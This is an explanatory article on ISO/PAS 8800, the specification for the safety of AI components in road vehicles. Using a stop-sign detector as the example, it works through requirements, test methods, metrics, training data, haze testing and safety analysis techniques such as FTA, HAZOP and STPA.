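# ISO/PAS 8800: verification, validation and safety analysis of AI components in road vehicles

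## What ISO/PAS 8800 covers and the terms it uses

ISO/PAS 8800 is the international specification on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) in road vehicles. It covers components such as a neural network that finds stop signs in camera images, or one that estimates how much charge is left in a battery. ISO published it in December 2024 as *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification, a document that needs less agreement among national standards bodies than a full International Standard. ISO's working group 14, Safety and Artificial Intelligence, is responsible for it. The group is part of subcommittee SC 32 (electrical and electronic components) of technical committee TC 22 (road vehicles).

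Carmakers already had safety standards for electronics and software, but these suit machine learning poorly. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. Engineers cannot tell whether a trained network meets a safety requirement by inspecting it, and the network's behaviour depends on its training data, so flaws in the data can cause unpredictable behaviour in rare situations. The paper, from the Swedish research institute RISE, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a battery-charge estimator.

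Readers can see the contents list, foreword, introduction and scope of ISO/PAS 8800 without buying it, but must rely on secondary sources for its requirements. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British Standards Institution (BSI), restates many of them.

### Scope

The specification applies to series-production road vehicles, except mopeds, whose safety-related electrical or electronic systems use AI. Its scope statement excludes one-off systems in special vehicles, such as those designed for drivers with disabilities, and the development of AI outside the vehicle. If a roadside unit detects objects and sends the detections to the car, the car's developer has to deal with the interaction, but the roadside unit can be developed using guidance from its own field. The specification mainly covers machine learning in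 general and does not go into the details of any single method, such as deep neural networks.

The specification covers a use of AI if someone can foreseeably allocate a safety requirement to it. This can be because the AI performs the function itself or because it acts as a safety mechanism that monitors something else.

ISO/PAS 8800 excludes hazard analysis and risk analysis, which are done at the vehicle level. There, engineers following the older standard ISO 26262 rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how well they can control it. These ratings lead to an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which sets how strict the development has to be (*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, 2026). Work under ISO/PAS 8800 starts afterwards, with the safety requirements that the vehicle's developers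 have allocated to the AI.

ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle has already been translated into error rates or other measurable targets for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises this assumption, arguing that no such breakdown exists for level 3 systems, which drive the car themselves but can call on the driver to take over. If the criticism is right, a component can meet every target even though the targets have little justification, so an assessor has to ask where they came from.

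### Three documents, one perception system

ISO 26262, now in its second edition (2018), deals with malfunctions, such as a broken connection, a programming mistake or a memory cell that flips. ISO 21448 (2022) deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns functions that are unsafe even though nothing has failed. Its central term is *functional insufficiency*, which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) divides into gaps in the requirements ("insufficiency of specification") and technical limits of the system ("performance insufficiency"). A camera that low sun can blind has a performance insufficiency, even if every part works as its maker intended.

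ISO/PAS 8800 tailors or extends both standards for AI. It adapts clauses of ISO 26262 to address malfunctions of an AI system and builds on the concepts of ISO 21448 to address functional insufficiencies. In an August 2024 draft, ISO listed the relevant parts of ISO 26262 as parts 4, 6 and 8, which cover system development, software development and supporting processes. The final introduction refers only to "relevant clauses".

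A project does not always need all three documents. ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on awareness of the situation around the vehicle, derived from sensors and processing algorithms. A stop-sign detector needs all three documents. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, to which ISO/PAS 8800 applies but ISO 21448 does not. Skoglund and colleagues found ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 sufficient for their battery-charge estimator, which has no complex sensors. ISO also notes that ISO 26262 alone is enough for some simple AI technology.

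Developers need three nested terms to divide the work inside one function. Skoglund and colleagues report the definitions from the full text of ISO/PAS 8800. An *AI model* is a construct that draws inferences from inputs, such as a trained neural network with its weights. An *AI component* is either an AI model or the processing before or after it. An *AI system* is an element of the vehicle that contains one or more AI components. The larger vehicle system around the AI system is the *encompassing system*.

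ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and the AI models in it. ISO 26262 still covers everything else, including AI components that are not models. For Hawkins's example of a stop-sign system, this rule gives the following division.

| Part | Term | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Element outside the AI system | ISO 26262 for faults, ISO 21448 for limits such as glare |
| Pre-processing that evens out light, removes noise and rejects unusable images | AI component, but not an AI model | ISO 26262 |
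| Network that draws a box around each sign and labels it | AI model | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Pre-processing and network together | AI system | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Object database and decision component, if they contain no AI | Elements of the encompassing system | ISO 26262 |
| Stopping at stop signs, as a function of the car | Encompassing system | ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 |

The pre-processing can count as an AI component even if it contains no AI, because of its place in the AI system. Its developers assess it under ISO 26262 as ordinary software, then test it again under ISO/PAS 8800 when they integrate it with the network.

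### From root cause to hazard

*STEAM & MoSAFE (2023)* describes the causal chain behind ISO 21448. A *triggering condition*, meaning a combination of circumstances in the driving scene, activates a functional insufficiency in an element. The element then produces a wrong output, which contributes to hazardous vehicle behaviour. Clause 6.7 of ISO/PAS 8800 adds a causal model of where an AI system's insufficiencies come from, and developers derive safety requirements and countermeasures from that model.

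A car approaches a stop sign in fog, but its developers trained the detector on images with hardly any fog. This gap in the data is the root cause. The network's resulting weakness at recognising signs with faded colours and edges is a performance insufficiency. If nobody had earlier listed fog among the conditions the detector must handle, there is also an insufficiency of specification, which testing against the written requirements would not reveal.

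On clear days this weakness has no effect. The triggering condition is fog at this junction combined with this particular sign, which may be half hidden by a branch. *STEAM & MoSAFE* counts the missed object as part of the condition. When the condition occurs, the network returns no bounding box for the sign. This is an *AI error*, a wrong result from an AI component or system.

One such error is not a hazard by itself because, as Hawkins explains, the camera delivers many frames of each sign, and the decision component has several chances to establish that the sign is there. The hazard arises if the misses continue until the car can no longer brake in time and it enters the junction without stopping. If another vehicle is crossing, people may be hurt.

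The term AI error covers a wrong result whatever its cause. A flipped bit in the processor's memory could make the same box disappear, even with a sound network and no fog. The vehicle would behave the same way, but the developers would have to look for the cause in the hardware and turn to ISO 26262 for the remedy. Hawkins restates the requirement that developers fulfil ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and classic systematic faults. His example deals only with errors that come from functional insufficiencies.

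### The order of work

Developers begin with requirements (Clause 9). The vehicle's safety requirements are usually too coarse for a neural network, so developers refine them into *AI safety requirements* that they can test on the AI system. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the inputs to this step under ISO/PAS 8800: the functional requirements, the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, the definition of its input space, the safety properties it should have, the results of safety analyses and any insufficiencies found in operation. In Hawkins's restatement, each refined requirement must trace back to an allocated safety requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of an insufficiency.

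The *input space* is the range of inputs that the AI system must handle. Hawkins describes it both in real-world terms, such as a foggy junction, and in terms of data, such as the size and resolution of the images. For the real-world description, he uses the *operational design domain* (ODD), which is the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the driving function is meant to work. Changing the camera alters the data description even if the roads stay the same.

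The next steps are data (Clause 11) and design (Clause 10). The developers specify what the datasets must contain and analyse them for gaps that could lead to a violation of the AI safety requirements. They also choose and justify a type of model, and decide on measures in the architecture or training process. One of the restated design requirements is that developers train an AI model on a training dataset and evaluate it on a "validation dataset". "Validation" has its usual machine learning meaning here, so the score on such a dataset is not a safety validation.

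Clause 12 covers testing for verification and safety validation. *Verification* shows that the AI system meets its AI safety requirements. *Safety validation* shows that the safety requirements allocated to the AI system are met once it is part of the encompassing system. A detector can pass verification on stored images but fail validation in the car, for example because its results reach the brakes too late. *Robustness* and *generalization* matter throughout the tests. Robustness means that performance holds up under expected input disturbances, such as haze or sensor noise, and generalization means that the model performs well on inputs that were not in its training data.

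Clause 13 covers safety analysis. Skoglund and colleagues say it aims to establish confidence that AI errors are sufficiently unlikely to violate the AI safety requirements. When a test fails, analysts estimate how the failure affects safety and look for its root cause in the requirements, the data or the model's design. Developers may then return to any earlier step, depending on the findings.

The *assurance argument* combines the results into a structured case, made of claims, evidence and stated assumptions, that the system is acceptably safe. The document covers it early, in Clause 8, and *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework* puts its construction at the start of the life cycle. Hawkins similarly adds a fragment of the argument after each phase. Starting early is sensible because a team that waits until after testing may find that it never collected some of the evidence.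 Clause 14 covers operation, including field data, periodic re-evaluation of the argument and the retraining of models.

An AI system may be unable to meet its requirements because the team lacks suitable data, the model does not generalize to new conditions, or the evidence is insufficient. Hawkins reports that developers must inform those responsible for the encompassing system when this happens, or when the AI system meets its requirements in only part of the input space. The vehicle's designers can then add another kind of sensor, for example, or narrow the conditions in which the function may operate.

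### No detailed requirements for an acceptable risk

In the introduction, ISO says it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements on the process or product characteristics" that would reduce an AI system's residual risk (the risk that remains after all safety measures) to an acceptably low level. ISO attributes this to the wide range of applications, each with its own safety requirements, and the speed at which the technology changes.

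ISO/PAS 8800 offers guidance on adapting ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It also gives principles for building an assurance argument for each project, with proposals for reducing risk step by step during design and operation. The eight annexes, which include an example argument and a collection of performance metrics, are informative, so conformance does not require following them.

The requirements that Hawkins restates fit this description. For example, every test case for an AI component needs pass/fail criteria, but no figure is specified. The thresholds in his stop-sign example are illustrative and do not come from the requirements. Two manufacturers could therefore follow the same clauses and set different limits, and each would have to justify its own.

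### Status and revision

The 2024 edition is still the published text, but ISO has decided to revise it. ISO's catalogue lists the document at stage 90.92, "to be revised", and the Serbian standards institute, which mirrors the catalogue, dates the decision to 10 February 2026. On 16 March 2026, ISO abandoned a proposal for another publicly available specification, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*.

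On 7 October 2026 ISO registered two projects for full International Standards to replace ISO/PAS 8800. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the vocabulary and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements that do not depend on the type of AI or its application. Later parts are to refine these for particular methods such as machine learning. Both projects are at stage 20.00, meaning only that they have entered the work programme. In June 2026 Working group 14 began a technical report on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases.

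ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), numbered ISO/TS 5083, is a companion document for automated driving. It covers level 3 and level 4 systems. Level 4 systems need no driver to take over within their operating conditions. Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the automated driving systems the document covers. ISO/TS 5083 is also due for revision, and ISO registered the project for its next edition on 1 December 2025.

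## Testing a neural network against its safety requirements

Hawkins restates the following requirements from Clause 12, on verification and safety validation:

- Developers verify the AI system to gather evidence that it conforms to its AI safety requirements, and to gain confidence that it has no unintended functions or properties.
- They test each AI component that can run by itself, and also the integrated AI system.
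- They derive the test cases for components by best practice, which includes a suitable combination of methods from Part 6 of ISO 26262.
- They give each of these test cases pass/fail criteria.
- The test cases must adequately verify the component's requirements within the input space specified for the AI system.
- Developers set out the steps for joining components into larger ones until the AI system is complete. They then verify that the result matches the planned architecture and meets the AI safety requirements.
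- They then carry out safety validation in the encompassing system.

Developers produce a verification report, the integrated AI system and a validation report.

Unintended functions are hard to test for because no requirement describes them. For example, in *DeepCert*, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained networks to tell seven German speed signs apart, then covered the test images with artificial haze until only a plain colour remained. On one sign, their two best networks appeared robust, losing hardly any accuracy, because both gave that sign's label to a blank image. In a car, such a network could report a speed limit when fog completely blocks the camera's view.

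### Test cases borrowed from ordinary software

The methods from ISO 26262-6 are requirements analysis, equivalence classes, boundary values and error guessing. For example, a program might sound a warning above 130 km/h. All lower speeds follow the same path through the code, so they form an equivalence class, and a test at 80 km/h can stand for the rest. Boundary tests at 129, 130 and 131 km/h show whether the programmer wrote "at least" instead of "more than". Error guessing relies on experience, so a tester might disconnect the speed sensor because earlier programs crashed when that happened.

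These methods fit images poorly. A network may find one stop sign in medium fog and miss the next, even though both seem to belong to the same equivalence class. Paterson and colleagues list six images of the same speed sign and the haze level at which one small network first misread each. On a scale from 0 (clear) to 1 (nothing visible), the levels range from 0.45 to 0.83. At 0.5, the network misreads one image and reads the other five correctly, so a single test image would not have represented the group.

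Testing at boundary values has a similar problem, because a network's errors need not cluster near a limit that developers set, such as a maximum fog density. Error guessing mostly identifies images that people find difficult, but networks also fail on images that look easy.

The methods can still help to organise a test set. Hawkins's verification data contain extra images at the extremes of each environmental feature, which amounts to boundary testing. They also use error guessing, by including combinations that are hard for human drivers or caused trouble for earlier automated systems, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. But each group needs many images and a pass criterion expressed as a rate.

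### Test methods for AI models

Skoglund and colleagues recommend adding AI-specific methods to the traditional ones. Statistical testing measures a rate, such as the share of signs detected, on a large sample, with a confidence interval. Testers can compare this rate directly with a requirement if the sample resembles what the car will meet on the road.

In cross-validation, developers divide the data into, say, five parts and train the network five times, each time leaving out a different part for testing. If the five scores differ widely, performance depends on which images were in the training data. The scores measure the training method more than the network installed in the car.

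In gradient-guided search, the tester calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's output, changes the image in the direction that most weakens the stop-sign detection, and repeats this until the network no longer detects the sign. With sampling methods, the tester concentrates on parts of the input space where errors are more likely. If the first round shows many misses at dusk, the next includes more dusk images. Both methods find weaknesses quickly, but the network's failure rate on these selected images does not show how often it would fail on the road.

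In robustness testing, developers add noise or other disturbances to the input and measure how performance changes. Skoglund and colleagues did this for their battery-charge estimator by injecting faults into its sensor inputs. Explainability methods partly show how a model reaches its decisions, for example with a map of the pixels that most influenced a detection. If the map for a stop sign highlights the pole instead of the red octagon, the network may have learned a shortcut that fails when a sign hangs on a wall. The list also includes test cases that experts design from their knowledge of the field or from reviews of the model and its data.

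According to Skoglund and colleagues, formal methods cannot determine whether an opaque model fulfils its safety requirements. Paterson and colleagues used them more narrowly, to prove that no haze level up to a given limit changes the label of a particular image. They did this for 30 images with their two simplest networks and found the same limits as with ordinary testing. Each proof covers only one image and one mathematical model of haze, so it does not support a claim about all stop signs in an operational design domain.

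### Virtual and physical tests

Test drives alone rarely produce enough unusual situations. Skoglund and colleagues therefore suggest adding virtual tests, including synthetic images, provided developers validate the whole process that generates them and check how well the results correlate with real data.

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared the networks' scores on artificially altered images with their scores on real photographs taken in bad weather or at night. A correlation of 1 between the two sets of scores would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly.

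| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 changes | All adverse conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial changes are a reliable proxy for comparing networks overall. The support is weak for fog, because artificial frost predicted the results in real fog better than artificial fog did. Even a high correlation would show only that networks that do better on synthetic images tend to do better on the road, not that a network scoring 0.90 on synthetic images would also score 0.90 on the road.

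Safety validation combines field tests with virtual ones. Skoglund and colleagues add that methods for detecting inputs unlike the training data can help. Validating a stop-sign function means testing whether the car stops before the junction. Hawkins's example ends with component verification, so it includes no integration or validation results.

### The stop-sign detector and its metrics

Hawkins starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. The number of signs a car is likely to meet over that distance then determines the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. To turn this probability into requirements for single frames, the developers consider the camera's frame rate, how many detections the decision component needs and how far from the sign the car must start braking. Hawkins gives no figures for these steps, so a reader cannot recalculate the resulting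 limits.

| Requirement | Content |
|---|---|
| SR1 | Detect stop signs on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames where one stands within 80 m |
| SR2 | Avoid detecting a stop sign where there is none, with a figure of 99% per frame |
| SR3 | Place stop signs within 1.2 m of their true position |
| MLR1 | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs |
| MLR2 | Maintain this over the stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign |

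SR2 is ambiguous. Where no sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins probably means that the component must report no sign in more than 99% of such frames. Read literally, the sentence could also forbid only false detections with a probability above 99%, which would allow almost any detector to pass. Even under the stricter reading, an error rate of 1% at 25 frames per second produces a false detection every four seconds on average (own calculation), so the decision component has to filter them out.

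MLR1 combines the three safety requirements in one score, which takes several steps to define. *Intersection over union* (IoU) measures how well the predicted box fits the true one. It is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Testers usually count a detection as correct if the label is right and the IoU exceeds a chosen limit, often 0.5. *Precision* is the share of reported signs that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real signs the detector finds.

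The detector gives each report a confidence score. If testers accept reports with lower scores, recall rises and precision usually falls. *Average precision* is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and *mean average precision* (mAP) is its mean over all classes of sign. For stop signs alone, the two are equal. Hawkins does not state the IoU limit, and without it a threshold of 0.90 has no definite meaning.

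A composite score can also hide which requirement fails. Suppose one detector finds 90% of stop signs with no false reports but misses the rest. A second finds every sign, but at every confidence setting one in ten of its reports is false. Both have an average precision of 0.90 and pass MLR1 (own calculation). The first falls short of SR1's 95% target, and the second may violate SR2. The score does not show whether a detector meets SR2, because precision depends on how many images without a stop sign the testers include.

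Position is harder still because IoU compares areas in an image, whereas SR3 sets a distance in metres. Hawkins wants developers to show that a box poor enough to violate the mAP requirement also violates the distance limit. Safety depends on the converse, that the box is poor enough to count as an error whenever the position is wrong by more than 1.2 m.

That may not hold along the line of sight. If the car estimates distance from the size of the box, an IoU limit of 0.5 would accept boxes that place a sign anywhere from 57 to 113 m away when its true distance is 80 m (own calculation, for boxes with the same centre and shape). A developer can use mAP to compare models, but should test SR1, SR2 and SR3 separately.

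### Missed frames and missed signs

SR1 limits the share of frames in which the detector misses a sign, but the danger comes from missing the same sign in every frame. At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 m in just under six seconds, during which a camera running at 25 frames per second records about 144 frames. A detector that misses each sign in seven scattered frames meets the 95% target, and the car still stops. A detector that misses one sign in twenty for the whole approach but finds the others in every frame also reaches 95%, but the car would drive through one stop sign in twenty.

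*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through a similar problem in aviation. A neural network checks camera images from a taxiing aircraft for "no entry" signs, and the software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of 12 images. The safety assessment allows at most 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. If each image has the same chance of a miss and the misses are independent, a miss rate of about 0.124 per image just meets the target. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which leaves some margin.

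Successive images show almost the same scene, so a network that misses a sign in one is likely to miss it in the next. Pai accepts assuming that errors in successive images are independent when setting the requirement, but not during verification, which must use realistic, correlated images.

With misses in 5% of frames, Pai's six-out-of-twelve rule would miss about one sign in two million if the errors were independent, but one in twenty if they all fell on the same signs (own calculations). Developers of the stop-sign detector would therefore need recordings of complete approaches and a pass criterion for each sign, such as enough detections before the car comes within braking distance of it.

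### The data

Hawkins's developers use about 52,000 camera images from German roads, covering 43 classes of sign. They set aside 20% of each class for internal testing. People who took no part in development create a separate verification set, so that the developers' choices do not shape the final test.

The data must meet five requirements. The images must be sufficiently representative of those from the vehicle's camera (DR1), all signs must be ones found on UK roads (DR2), and each box must enclose the whole sign even if something hides part of it (DR3). The data must also include equal numbers of images for every sign in the UK's traffic sign regulations (DR4) and images of each viable combination of the environmental features in MLR2 (DR5).

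Some of these requirements are easier to verify than others. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a dataset that must contain at least 10,000 images, which anyone can check by counting. There is no such test for whether a dataset is "sufficiently representative". Hawkins's developers used a different camera from the one on the target vehicle and argue that the two have comparable performance and identical resolution.

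DR5 is demanding because there are so many combinations of features. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, while ambient light, obscuration and damage have three. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 over 43 classes (own calculation). The dataset has too few images to cover them all, even if every image showed a different combination.

The real number is lower, since some combinations are not viable and the developers merged rare classes, such as warnings about particular wildlife. Hawkins does not say which combinations remain. The developers found too few images with heavy rain and filled gaps with synthetic ones, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. DR5 could instead require every *pair* of feature levels to occur, which is only 183 pairs per class (own calculation). The developers would then have to justify leaving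 out interactions between three or more features.

Hawkins does not name the dataset, but its size and number of classes match the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes that benchmark as 51,840 images in 43 classes, taken from about ten hours of daytime video. It has 30 images of each physical sign, so each class has only about 40 different signs on average. Stallkamp and colleagues kept all images of one sign in the same subset so that the training and test data would be independent. Hawkins does not mention this precaution for the 20% split. If the developers divided the images at random, the internal test would contain signs that the network had already seen.

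If this is the dataset, it also suits the task poorly. Its publisher, the Institut für Neuroinformatik, describes a classification problem in which every image shows one sign with a narrow border. Testing on such images cannot show whether a detector finds a small sign in a whole street scene, or whether it reports a sign where there is none. The institute has a companion dataset for detection, *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, but it contains only 900 images.

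### The haze test

Fog is particularly challenging for the target vehicle's sensors, so Hawkins's developers test it with DeepCert, the method of Paterson and colleagues. For each pixel, DeepCert mixes the original colour *x* with a haze colour *C*:

*x′* = (1 − *ε*)*x* + *εC*

At *ε* = 0 the image is unchanged, at 0.5 half of each pixel's value comes from the haze, and at 1 only the haze colour remains. For each image, DeepCert searches for the haze level at which the network first gives a wrong label. It tests the middle of the range, keeps the half in which the label changes from right to wrong, and repeats until the interval is small enough. The results for all images give a curve of accuracy against haze. Hawkins reports that the selected model keeps the required mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

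Paterson and colleagues published DeepCert for image classifiers, whose answer for each image is either right or wrong. The stop-sign component is a detector that returns boxes, and mAP is a score for a whole set of images. A tester could add the same level of haze to every image and recalculate mAP for each level, but Hawkins does not explain how the developers adapted the method. The selected network is called "Model 3b". The DeepCert paper also has a model 3B, which classifies cropped speed signs, but the shared name does not prove they are the same model. An assessor should ask which network, images and metric produced the curve.

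MLR2 specifies fog as none, low, medium or high, and Hawkins does not say which of these corresponds to a haze level of 0.5. DeepCert applies the same haze to the whole image, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Under the usual exponential law for light in fog, a level of 0.5 for a sign 80 m away corresponds to a visibility of about 350 m. At a visibility of 100 m, the level for that sign rises to about 0.91 (own calculations, taking visibility as the distance at which 5% of contrast remains). The test may therefore leave out fog that drivers regularly meet, unless the operational design domain excludes it.

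Hawkins interprets MLR2 as requiring the component to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but gives no human result for comparison. Stallkamp and colleagues obtained a human baseline for their algorithms by having 32 people classify the images in their test set. A fair comparison with the detector would show people whole scenes, in the same fog and for a similarly short time.

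The haze result does not show how the network performs on the other five features either. In experiments by Paterson and colleagues, one network performed relatively well with haze but poorly with changes in contrast. The network that was most accurate on clear images also became less accurate than another once haze exceeded about 0.7. Hawkins presents a result only for haze, whereas MLR2 also requires results for rain, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage.

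### From German images to UK roads

The haze test is at most evidence of robustness, meaning that the network keeps its performance when a known formula disturbs images of a known kind. The evidence is weaker if the developers used the same formula to make foggy training images, since the network may have learned to handle the formula rather than fog. An independent verification team does not solve this problem by itself. It would also have to use other recordings and, ideally, real fog.

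It is also unclear whether the detector generalizes to the UK. Hawkins's developers removed German signs that do not apply there. This helps with DR2 but adds no British signs, so 43 German classes cannot satisfy DR4. The synthetic dataset *Synset Signset Germany* (2025) has 211 classes of German sign, so 43 is far from complete even for Germany. Stop signs are red octagons in both countries, but British traffic drives on the left, and the objects that a network could mistake for a stop sign, such as shopfronts and advertisements, also differ. Adding synthetic rain to images of German streets does not remove these differences.

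Pai argues that the distinction between robustness and generalization matters less for safety, because failures on disturbed inputs usually mean that developers defined the input space too narrowly. He proposes a single permitted error rate, split between disturbed inputs and other new inputs. Under this proposal, a good result in haze would cover only the first part. The developers would need recordings of UK roads from the target vehicle's camera for the second part, including long stretches without stop signs.

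## Analysing why an AI component fails and choosing safety measures

When a stop-sign detector fails a test in thick fog, its developers must work out how dangerous the failure is, what caused it and how to deal with it. Clause 13 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers this analysis. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, lists three aims for it: to find faults and AI errors that could violate the AI safety requirements, to analyse their causes, and to support measures against them. ISO describes the approach as "focused on insufficiencies", so it mainly concerns systems in which nothing has broken.

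Developers can begin their analysis before a test fails. Hawkins restates a design-phase requirement to analyse the AI system's outputs to determine whether the system can meet its safety requirements. Developers must also analyse its architectural elements, but only "where reasonably practicable".

### From a failed test to a safety measure

After a failed test, analysts first judge the risk. If the component missed a stop sign in fog, they would ask how often the car meets such fog at a junction and whether the component keeps missing the sign throughout the approach. They would also check whether another source, such as a map of stop signs, would still make the car brake.

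The search for the root cause might then look like this:

| Possible root cause | Evidence for it | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement: nobody specified fog this thick | The recording lies outside the specified input space | Extend the requirement, or exclude such fog from the operating conditions |
| Dataset: too few foggy images | Misses become rarer after retraining with more real fog | Collect more recordings in fog |
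| Model: the network shrinks images until distant signs disappear | More data does not help, but a higher resolution does | Change the input size or architecture |
| Process: annotators skipped signs they could barely see | A second look at foggy images reveals unlabelled signs | Correct the instructions and labels, then retrain |

Skoglund and colleagues divide the measures into prevention, detection and control. More foggy training images may prevent some misses, a visibility sensor can detect fog, and driving more slowly limits the consequences of a late detection. If these measures are not enough, the vehicle's developers may have to exclude thick fog from the operating conditions.

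After retraining, the developers repeat all the tests, not just those in fog, because retraining changes the whole network and better results in fog may come with worse results at night. They also need new fog recordings, because if they added the failed images to the training data, a pass on those images is little evidence that the network will work on other images in fog.

### Fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and STPA

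The Qualcomm engineers and the software company Ansys name the same six techniques for this analysis: fault tree analysis, FMEA, HAZOP, STPA, event tree analysis and Bayesian networks. Engineers first used most of them on systems whose parts fail in known ways, such as a valve that sticks. A single neural network weight has no such failure mode, because nobody can say how raising it slightly would affect stop sign detection. Analysts instead study datasets, development steps and wrong outputs.

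In *fault tree analysis* (FTA), analysts start from an unwanted event and work down to its causes. They use an AND gate where several causes must occur together and an OR gate where one is enough. For a car that drives through a stop sign, an AND gate might join "the detector misses the sign" and "the map does not contain the sign". The branch below the detector's miss ends in conditions such as fog or a gap in the training data. Analysts may multiply the probabilities of the two joined events only if the events are independent. Here they may not be, because a temporary sign at roadworks could be missing from the map and also look unlike the signs in the training data.

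*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, from the ways each part can fail to the effects on the system. A detector's failure modes are wrong outputs: a missed sign, a false report, a wrong label, a misplaced box or a late result. Skoglund and colleagues cite *A Safety Analysis Method for Perceptual Components in Automated Driving* by Salay, Angus and Czarnecki (2019) as their example of FMEA.

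A single wrong output is often harmless, so *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) analyses sequences of wrong outputs. A *hazardous misperception pattern* combines a driving scenario with the sequences that would cause a crash in it. In one example, the car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. The pattern contains the sequences in which the detector misses or misplaces an approaching vehicle and so the car turns too early.

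For each pattern, Salay and colleagues limit the crash rate through three factors: how often the scenario occurs, how often the wrong outputs occur in it, and how often the combination leads to a crash. Suppose a car meets a stop sign every 10 km, the detector misses one sign in 100,000 for the whole approach, and one in ten of these misses causes a crash. The misses would then cause one crash per 10 million km (own calculation with invented figures).

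The patterns describe the driving task, not a particular network, so developers can keep them after retraining and remeasure only the rates. But a change to the planning software could alter which sequences are dangerous. The calculation also assumes that the analysts found every dangerous pattern and that all other components work as designed.

*Hazard and operability analysis* (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry. A team of experts combines guide words such as "no", "less" and "early" with each step of a process, then looks for causes and consequences of the deviation. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, adapted the method for an underwater robot that uses a neural network to find its dock. They apply it at three levels:

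| Level | Deviation | Consequence | Cause | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | No action | Erratic path | Brief loss of camera data | Acoustic guidance as a second source |
| Development | Wrong label | Low accuracy | Annotator's mistake | Sanity check of labels |
| Inside the model | Wrong extraction of image features | Wrong output | Unsuitable filter size | Match the filter size to the data |

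The guide word "less", which a chemical engineer might apply to water, here refers to an amount of data. Qi and colleagues add guide words such as "perturbed", for interference by an attacker, and "incapable", for data that nobody can label. Inside the model, the unit of analysis is a layer or, for larger networks, a block of layers.

Teams can skip this innermost level if measures at the other levels deal with every hazard. That seems sensible, because many of the entries at this level are general design advice, such as using more layers, and do not explain why a particular object was missed. One measure against wrong labels is just a target to keep the classifier's accuracy above an unspecified value *X*. Qi and colleagues link causes across levels through shared guide words, but acknowledge that experts may choose different words for the same problem.

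*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a method for finding unsafe commands. Analysts define the losses and hazards to avoid, draw the control loops between software, vehicle and people, identify commands that would be unsafe in some situations, and work out how each could arise. For instance, offering hands-off driving is safe on a motorway but may be unsafe on the road next to it. The analysis includes the driver, who may accept the offer because it normally appears only on suitable roads.

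The main drawback of STPA is the amount of material it produces. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of items can grow exponentially and proposes using language models for the repetitive parts. *UniSTPA* (2025) applies STPA to end-to-end driving, in which a learned system turns sensor data directly into a driving path or commands. Annex E of ISO/PAS 8800 contains an STPA example of about five pages, but the free preview includes only the annex's title.

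Analysts can also start from known weaknesses of neural networks. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) uses a list of such "safety concerns" to organise the search for functional insufficiencies. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) combine hazard analysis with security threat analysis for weaknesses such as poor generalisation and poor robustness. Combining them is useful because fog and a sticker placed by an attacker can both make a detector miss a stop sign.

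### Analysing the dataset

According to the contents list of ISO/PAS 8800, dataset safety analysis (11.4.3) takes up about six pages, as many as the whole of Clause 13. In Hawkins's restatement, developers must look for gaps in a dataset, identify the root causes of those gaps, and specify countermeasures in the dataset requirements.

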